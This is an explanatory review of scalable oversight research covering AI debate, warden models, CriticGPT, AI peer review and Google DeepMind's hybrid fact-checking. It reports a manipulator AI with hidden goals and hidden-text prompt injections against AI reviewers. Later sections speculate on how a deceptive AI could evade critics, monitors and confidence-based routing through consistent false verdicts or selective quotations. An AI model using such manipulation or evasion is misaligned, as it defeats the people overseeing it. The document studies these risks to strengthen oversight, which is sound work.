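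When information is hidden from the judge, a second debater can help by revealing it. Suppose the question is why a character left town, and the debater with the false answer quotes an ambiguous line. A lone adviser could stop there, but an opponent can quote the next line, which settles the question for the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also attributes debate's advantage over consultancy to bringing the judge evidence from the passage.

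Oversight has many problems like this. A reviewer with thousands of lines of code is allowed to read all of them but doesn't have time, so a debater could help by pointing to the line that matters. It's less clear that debate helps a reviewer who lacks expertise, because they may not understand the line.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. Its adviser is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. A real AI system gives its best answer and is usually right much more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges had beaten this kind of advice from a modern frontier model.

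### Debate against prior beliefs

Two newer studies tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated the claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of their judges started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

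| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, much of debate's advantage came from helping judges keep right answers. When a single adviser argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, about half gave up that answer. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of debates. A false argument seems much less likely to mislead judges when an opponent answers it.

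The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study is probably an overestimate. Judges in the debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so even if the debate had confused them all into guessing at random, their accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with people or with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after judges read the debate, which is likely a fairer estimate of the gain.

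Either way, the judges did much worse than AI models working alone. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the same questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 93%. Carro and colleagues chose both because they were weaker than the debater. Asking either model directly would have been more accurate, but debate is meant for cases where we can't trust the model's own answer. In those cases, 59% accuracy may be better than nothing, but it would be a very noisy signal for training.

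Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts into a group vote that gave more weight to confident judges. Its accuracy was 65%, up from 46% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further. Verdicts that judges gave with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. A company could accept those verdicts and send the other items to someone with more expertise.

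### Judges and rhetoric

Debate fails if judges reward the better speaker instead of the better case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether they do, using detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick. The tricks were putting a favourable point first to influence how judges saw the rest, adding length, using impressive jargon and including logical fallacies.

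Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four tricks seemed to help by similar amounts, but the samples were too small to confirm the effect of any one.

The shift is slightly larger than the seven points that Rahman and colleagues' judges gained from debate, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. It may also be larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. But training selects in a similar way: debaters rewarded for winning will learn whatever works on the judges, including tricks like these. Both sides would learn them, so the effects might cancel out, but Liu and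 colleagues changed only one side at a time.

### A second model that warns the overseer

Another way to protect people from a persuasive AI is to have a second AI watch the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls this second AI a warden. It reads each exchange and can send the person a private note, such as a warning that the other AI is using guilt to push a risky plan. It can't block anything, and the person makes the decision.

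In the experiment, 120 participants each talked to an AI in four situations: hiring one of two candidates, choosing an investment, picking a business plan to present to a board, and giving a coding agent access to files. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Only one of the two groups of participants had a warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was a weaker model than the manipulator, Gemini 3 Flash.

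The manipulator succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden reduced the success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three situations, but in hiring the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant. Simulations with AI models in place of people suggest that the warden doesn't have to be very capable. A warden no stronger than the model it protected cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as strong as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. Explanations mattered much more than capability. In a separate simulation, manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the warden explained the danger than when it only gave a general warning.

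The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In hiring, for example, the warden tended to flag fair discussion of the candidates' weaknesses as steering. Some of the harm was mild, since people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered to send it the files it needed.

Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, presumably a far larger share than most overseers will meet. If a share q of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents about 35q bad decisions per 100 conversations and causes about 8.6(1 − q). When q is below about 20%, the warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents, so it is worth having only if the ones it prevents are more harmful than the ones it causes. If one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, they would have to be about 24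 times as harmful. That is plausible when an agent is asking for the password to a company's servers, but not when it is choosing between two fonts.

Wachowiak and colleagues did not tell the manipulator about the warden, so it had no reason to write messages that would get past both the warden and the person. A capable system that knew about the warden might try to do so. The researchers also instructed the warden to look for pressure and suspicious claims, so it may find nothing to report when an AI is sincerely wrong and explains itself calmly. The overseer would then have to find the mistake alone.

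## AI-written critiques of code and papers

A critic model is an AI system that reads another system's output and lists the honest mistakes in it, whereas a warden watches for manipulation. A person then deletes the complaints that are wrong, adds any that are missing, and decides what to do with the output. The idea is that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A reviewer might never suspect line 412 of a program, but if a critic flags it as a way to read private files, the reviewer can check it.

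### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate human-written critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Raters then read a summary of one aspect of a long text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could find. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. These raters listed about 50% more flaws than the others and took hardly any longer.

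A longer list could just mean that people had accepted bad critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues also used summaries that people had written to mislead. Each usually contained one deliberate flaw, which the writer had recorded.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
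| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped raters catch about two-thirds more of the deliberate flaws. The share of complaints that were valid stayed about the same, but the lists were longer, so the number of wrong complaints rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The experiment did not score the model's critiques on their own, so it can't show how much the raters added. The raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, but they probably contributed something, because critiques written by people were clearly more helpful than the model's at the time.

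The model also seemed better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An overseer can't check a flaw that the critique leaves out, and may even take the omission as a good sign, as the mammogram readers did when the AI left a tumour unmarked.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. They trained it as follows:

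1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and writes a description of it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The contractor ranks several AI-written critiques of the altered program, alongside their own description.
3. A second model learns to predict these rankings.
4. The critic practises writing critiques that the second model scores highly.

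This method applies reinforcement learning from human feedback to critiques instead of answers. The person who inserts a bug knows that a good critique should mention it. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program and could run the code, but CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries involved. Better programmers could surely have beaten the critic, but these contractors came from the pool of people who actually oversaw ChatGPT by rating its answers for training.

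Other contractors edited CriticGPT's draft. The table compares the three arrangements on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught.

| | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

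Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than unaided contractors. They made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone but did not find more of the bugs. This fits the general finding that when an AI is stronger than the person working with it, the team tends not to beat the AI alone. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided contractor's 63% of the time and the team's critique to an unaided contractor's 60% of the time, so adding a person made no visible difference to overall quality.

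This is mostly because the contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. Deleting comments removes false alarms but can't reveal a bug that the critic missed.

Removing false alarms can still be very useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 40 of those and 200 sound programs, so about 17% of its flags are real. If a person dismisses half of the false flags and keeps all the real ones, that share rises to 29%, and programmers waste less time on imaginary bugs. The 10 bugs the critic missed get through either way. If the person is tired and also dismisses one real flag in ten, 14 bugs get through.

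### Where the critic did not help

Most of these results concern critiques, not whether raters reached the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues measured verdicts directly in one experiment. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem and gave them 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

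The researchers suspect a mismatch in computing effort. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. A critic given more attempts might have done better. However, ChatGPT usually failed on these problems, so they are where an overseer would most want help.

A second reason for caution is that the inserted bugs are not the mistakes a model would naturally make, although they are harder to spot and more serious than the ones contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT learned to leave out some types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The programs were also short, and a critic that does well on short programs may miss a fault spread across several files.

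One result suggests that critics can help outside code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who saw the critique judged the answer substantially worse in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques were similarly harsh on only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from the critic picking out the worse answers, which is useful in itself. Some may come from people believing mistaken critiques, since nobody had an independent record of what was wrong.

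### AI reviews against expert reviews

Scientific peer review is a more current test. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, experts in the field read it and write a report on its flaws. The papers are long and difficult, like safety arguments or AI-written research.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The 124 papers reviewed came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their expert review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and once with web search and instructions written for AI.

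*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both GPT-5.5, the main judge, and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. GPT-5.5 came from a different company, and the editors judged a sample without knowing who wrote each review. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews scored better on every criterion they measured. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

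Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to using either AI models or editors to judge the reviews. AI models reason in similar ways, so one may be biased towards another's review. The editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would, so they couldn't judge the scientific depth of the comments.

King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style affected GPT-5.5's judgments, and they chose a judge unrelated to Claude. But if Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tend to favor the same kind of criticism, neither precaution would reveal it. The second objection is stronger, because an editor choosing between two reviews of a paper they haven't studied may pick the one that looks more thorough, just as a rater may when choosing between two answers they can't check. The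 lower rate of incorrect claims is harder to dismiss, because someone can check a claim about a paper against the paper.

AI reviews do less well when the judges are closer to the work. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In an evaluation of CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, expert scientists judged every point in each review separately. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, which is a stronger result than it would be against a typical reviewer. If a paper had three human reviewers, an AI exactly as good as a typical one would come first only a quarter of the time.

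Earlier comparisons at journals also had conflicting results. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington also mention a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human ones but did not test experts who started from an AI's draft, so their study can't show what a person adds to an AI critique. It suggests, though, that the contractors' contribution to CriticGPT may not last. In 2024 people invented fewer flaws than the critic did, so it made sense to have them delete its mistakes. If AI reviews now contain fewer false claims than expert ones, there is less to delete, and a person may delete valid criticisms.

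### An AI review for every paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried AI reviews at full scale for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system built on OpenAI's models reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages, using a code interpreter to test calculations and web search to look for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Every paper also had at least two human reviewers, and the AI gave no score or recommendation.

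Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

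Reviewers and chairs also compared what people and the AI had noticed:

- 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed.
- 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.
- 13.8% agreed that it had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

The second figure is the best sign in any of these studies that people add something to an AI's critique, but it is only the opinion of volunteers who may have wanted to believe that their own reviews were necessary. The third figure suggests that many people who thought the AI had found something new didn't change their view of the paper. Perhaps the new points were minor, or the reviewers may have stuck to their first judgement, as the kidney doctors did when they rejected about half of GPT-5's good corrections.

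Biswas and colleagues also had an AI insert 783 flaws into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and had another model check whether the reviews mentioned them. The system caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It caught 76% of flaws concerning correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53%, so some valid criticisms were lost when the system compiled and revised its final review. People might catch some of the flaws the system missed, but no human reviewers took the test.

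People may add most when judging significance, but their contribution there is also the hardest to prove. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that nobody can reliably establish a paper's novelty or importance when a decision is due. If an expert and an AI disagree about whether a result matters, there is no established answer to check them against. Wang and colleagues propose that whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a decision without independent scrutiny. The AAAI system followed this rule in part by leaving out scores.

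### Errors planted in clinical trials

Planting errors in a text lets researchers score reviewers against known answers. Li describes a 2026 study in which Brian and colleagues put deliberate errors into reports of clinical trials and compared how many people and AI models found. Two news reports presumably cover the same study. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude caught many more errors than human reviewers and worked faster. Gomenyuk's Russian article *Large language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies* (2026) reports a score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5.

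Human reviewers have done badly on such tests before. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into trial manuscripts. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

If an AI finds 99% of the errors, a human reviewer has almost nothing left to catch. A reviewer who spots a third of the errors the AI misses would catch one more for every 300 errors in total.

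Li replies that spotting planted errors has little in common with reviewing a life sciences paper. That is a fair point about peer review, where the harder question is often whether the experiment was worth doing. It is weaker for oversight, since much of an overseer's work is looking for specific faults. But researchers can only plant errors they understand, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that the AI would find a new kind of mistake, or one that most experts in the field also make.

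### When the AI reviews the reviewer

AI can also critique the human's review instead of the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a review soon after the reviewer submitted it and privately suggested improvements. It flagged rude remarks and comments that needed more detail, and pointed to passages in the paper that might answer the reviewer's questions.

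Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 cases came from reviewers who had used most of the suggestions, and the revised reviews were probably longer, which can sway judges. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for the rest, but the difference was not significant.

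Reviewers used 17.7% of all the suggestions. This figure is low mainly because most reviewers who received feedback never edited their reviews. Those who did revise used about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. Similarly, the share of AI code review comments that get acted on depends on how busy the programmers are as well as on how good the comments are.

Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve the reviewer's existing points, not to suggest new ones, so the scientific judgement stays with the person. That keeps the review largely independent of the AI, but it also limits how much the AI can help. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because it had to support each correction with a quotation from the paper. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors. Feedback like this could help an overseer turn "this code looks risky" into a complaint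 that someone can act on, but it would do little for an overseer who had not noticed the risk.

### Fooling the AI reviewer

A paper's author can also try to influence an AI reviewer. One method is to hide instructions to praise the work in the manuscript, for example as white text on a white page. *Invisible Text Injection* found that hidden instructions raised acceptance rates from 0% to nearly 100% in simulated medical peer review and made the models worse at detecting scientific flaws. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, extends the warning to scientific vetting tools more generally.

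The effect is probably smaller in current systems. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* tested the same trick on Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which were small even when new. Converting each page to an image before the AI reads it would also remove text that people can't see.

An overseer who reads the paper itself provides a safeguard, because invisible text has no effect on them. That safeguard is lost if they read only the AI's critique, as a busy overseer will be tempted to do with thousands of papers or code changes to get through.

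An AI system under supervision could mislead a critic without hiding anything, by putting a reassuring but false explanation next to faulty code. A critic built from the same model might well find the explanation convincing. Training could encourage this if it rewarded a model whenever the critic found nothing wrong, just as training on human ratings can reward work that only looks good. McAleese and colleagues did not test for this. They measured how well CriticGPT helped people review existing code, but considered it too expensive to train a new ChatGPT on the resulting ratings and see whether its code improved.

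## Fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind

An AI assistant can give an overseer a conclusion, as a critic model does, or only the evidence it found. Jain and colleagues tested both approaches with raters who check facts at Google DeepMind. Their study is the best evidence so far that people and an AI can judge outputs better together than either can alone, even when the AI is the better judge.

### The sentences, the raters and the AI

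The raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that certain elements fertilise algae. Three people with training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

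In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were available, Bridgers (2024) explained why the team chose fact-checking. It is a real safety problem, people already find it hard, and the right answer depends less on taste than it does when judging which of two replies is nicer. It also allows a kind of sandwiching, since the raters were worse at fact-checking than the AI, and the AI was worse than the experts.

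The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters could search the web. An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked through each sentence as follows:

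1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotations.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim was.

The same model can reach different verdicts on different runs, so the researchers ran it 50 times per sentence. A program discarded runs that broke the format, for example by misquoting a source, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs end in "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The lowest possible confidence is 0.5, when the runs split evenly.

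### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a single unaided rater on 75.1%. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%), so the AI was more accurate than the raters even when their ratings were combined.

Hybridization avoids the choice. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. That sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On those sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The overall gain over the AI alone is

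share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) = 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points,

which takes accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People also found these sentences harder than the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's did.

A gain of 1.6 points is about 30 sentences. The gain is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure it. But a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on using exactly 0.62.

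The method also saves a lot of human work, since nobody has to read the other 85% of the sentences, but this means that nobody catches the errors in them. The AI made about 236 errors in total, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. It was more confident about the other 125, so the raters never saw them. Even flawless raters could only have raised the hybrid's accuracy to about 93.5%.

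### Nine forms of assistance

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had low confidence in. The AI did worse than people on those sentences, but its searches could still be useful when its conclusion was wrong.

Researchers at Google DeepMind split a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's work. One of the nine saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the quotations the AI had picked. Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw a one-round debate, made up of two fact-checks of the same sentence that reached opposite verdicts.

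Only the search results with quotations made raters significantly more accurate. Raters who had them scored 73.3% on the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. (One chart in the paper puts the unaided score at 69.3%, which would reduce the gain from 6 points to 4, but 67.3% fits the detailed results better.) Raters who had the search results without quotations scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the AI picking out the relevant lines.

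The table shows the percentages as the number of sentences a typical rater would get right. The count of 50 in the last row is calculated from the other figures.

| What the rater saw | Right where AI was right (of 169) | Right where AI was wrong (of 111) | Right in total (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 120 | 68 | 188 |
| Search results and quotations | 134 | 71 | 205 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 145 | about 50 | 195 |

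Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best where the AI was right and worst where it was wrong, which is roughly the pattern expected from automation bias. They caught about 18 fewer of its errors than unaided raters did, even though the screen had warned them that the verdict could be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, also warns against raters being "spoon-fed" the answer.

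The quotations avoided this problem, but they did little to help people catch errors. Of the 17 extra sentences that raters got right, 14 were ones the AI had also judged correctly. The other three could easily be due to chance. So the quotations mainly stopped raters from overruling the AI when it was right. That is useful, and no other form of assistance did it without visibly reducing raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong.

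Showing a verdict isn't always this harmful. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases saw an AI's recommendations and still caught most of its mistakes. They gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

Debate neither misled raters nor helped them. Those who were given a debate scored 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group, though the difference could be chance. This was a weak version of the method, because nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides and these raters had twice as much to read as any other group. Many of them may have ignored the debate.

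The evidence result is also less certain than it looks, because it was the best of nine forms of help. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be up to a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ this much from the unaided group. In a partial repeat, where raters could double their pay by getting 80% right, accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without. The difference was in the same direction, but smaller and not statistically significant.

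Unaided raters with a bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those without one. The difference is barely significant, but raters with the bonus caught about six more errors, twice as many as the quotations added. The bonus did not stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw them.

### When to show the verdict

The figures in the table suggest a rule for choosing between these arrangements. Let a be the share of items on which the AI is right, and suppose that raters do as well on each kind of item as they did here. The expected percentages are then

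- rater with quotations: 79.3a + 64(1 − a)
- rater with quotations, reasoning and verdict: 86a + 45(1 − a)
- AI alone: 100a

When the AI is right on 60% of the items, as it was on the doubtful sentences, accuracy comes to about 73% with the quotations, 70% with the verdict and 60% with the AI alone. Showing the quotations is best until the AI is right about 74% of the time, and using the AI alone is best above about 76%. Showing the verdict is best only between those two points, and by very little.

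An ordinary trial could easily miss this. On the full set, where the AI is right 87.7% of the time, the same formulas give an accuracy of 81% for raters who see the verdict and 77% for those who see only quotations. A company that compared only those two groups would choose to show the verdict, although the AI alone would be more accurate than either group. The formulas rest on a crude assumption, since people also find the AI's confident sentences easier, but the results show why Jain and colleagues insist on testing assistance on the items that people will receive.

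### Practised raters

In a third wave, the researchers invited the same pool of raters back. About 470 people took part in each of four experiments covering all 1,918 sentences. Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The AI had not changed, so its lead over a single rater shrank from about 13 points to 5.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 doubtful sentences, raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were less accurate than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%). The more accurate people are on their own, the more accuracy they lose by deferring to an AI that is right only 60% of the time.

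| Method | Ratings per sentence | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | none | 87.7% |
| Hybrid, first wave, unaided | 5.5 | 89.3% |
| Hybrid, extra wave, with evidence | about 5.5 | 91.3% |
| Hybrid, third wave, unaided | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Hybrid, third wave, with evidence | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Hybrid, third wave, with full output | 3.6 | 88.9% |

Practice may not explain all of the improvement. Weak raters may have dropped out between waves, and some of those who stayed had also done fact-checking for other Google teams. Raters may also have worked more slowly in later waves. First-wave raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and third-wave raters about 13, although three of the four third-wave groups had assistance, which slows people down.

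### Voting, practice and evidence

The best result in the table, 91.3%, comes from an extra wave that the researchers ran to collect enough ratings for majority votes with evidence. It is two percentage points higher than the first wave's 89.3%, a statistically significant difference. But besides the change in evidence, many raters in the extra wave had more practice, because it was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers also did not assign raters to the waves at random.

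The side-by-side comparison is a better guide to the effect of evidence. Evidence raised single raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences by 6 points, or only 0.9 points on the full set. Between the first wave and the extra one, the majority's accuracy on those sentences rose by 13 points, from 71.3% to 84.5%. Voting can magnify a small individual improvement, so evidence may account for more than half of that rise. But practice probably accounts for a good part of it, since practised raters reached 90.3% in the third wave with no assistance and fewer votes.

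On the same 280 sentences, a single unaided rater's accuracy rose by about 7 points between waves, through practice or whatever else changed. Voting improved accuracy more than either practice or evidence did. In the extra wave, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts from the same ratings were right 84.5% of the time, a gain of over 9 points. In the third wave, which had fewer votes and more accurate raters, voting added about 3 points on the full set.

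Voting needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour. In the extra wave, raters judged about 15 sentences an hour, so five or so ratings on each of 280 sentences would take around 100 hours. The hybrid produced 67 more correct labels than the AI alone, which works out to roughly an hour and a half of human work per corrected label. That could be worthwhile for a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release, but it would be very expensive for millions of training examples.

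Jain evidently thinks there is more to gain. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reports that he helped start a nonprofit to keep people at the centre of AI development.

### How far the result carries

The labels used as ground truth came from people. The researchers reviewed some of them and found them very accurate, but even a few mistakes would matter, because a rater is more likely than the AI to make the same mistake as another person. Each time the raters agreed with a wrong label and the AI did not, correcting the label would lower the raters' score by one and raise the AI's by one. The first-wave majority beat the AI by about 30 sentences out of 280, so about 15 such labels would erase its lead, and about 34 would erase the lead of the raters who had evidence. Labels are also most likely to be wrong on sentences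 where the AI's own runs were almost evenly split.

Each item was also a single sentence about something a person could look up. A quotation from a health website can settle how much vitamin C adults need, but an assistant would need other evidence, such as a failing test or a line in an agent's log, to show whether a new piece of code has a security flaw or whether a safety argument holds. People may also soon have little to add on simple facts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 81.7% for a human majority.

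Hybridization also needs an AI whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. If the confidence scores had been unrelated to accuracy, the 280 sentences would have been a random sample, on which the AI would have scored 87.7% and the first-wave majority 80.6%. Giving them to people would have added about 20 errors instead of removing 30. Running a model many times to measure its confidence can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Jain and colleagues' AI was fairly well calibrated, but in Xu and colleagues' later tests a model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

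Finally, this AI was trying to get the facts right. A deceptive system could mislead raters with accurate quotations from badly chosen pages, because the format check guaranteed that quotations were genuine but not that they were representative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents for each claim one click away. Most people opened both documents every time, but participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts. They couldn't see where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

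Under confidence-based hybridization, a dishonest AI could keep a sentence from ever reaching a person by giving the same false verdict on all 50 runs. It might not even need to choose its quotations carefully.

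## Two 2026 tests on knowledge and safety tasks

Hybridization raised accuracy by 1.6 points at Google DeepMind, but the raters there judged single sentences that anyone could look up. Jain has since led two studies on harder material, including conversations in which an AI may be deceiving its user. Both found questions that people got right and AI got wrong, but neither found a reliable way to identify those questions. Jain also helped start the nonprofit Sampura Research, whose founders predict in *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, the post that announced it, that people will for many years have strengths AI lacks.

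### Four extra right answers

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues published a test built from 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, web searches, long stories, puzzles and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was taken as the AI answer. At least three lay raters, from a pool of more than 420 recruited online, also answered each question. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of short factual questions that GPT-5-mini had nearly mastered. They used 40% of the rest to tune rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, and tested them on the other 952.

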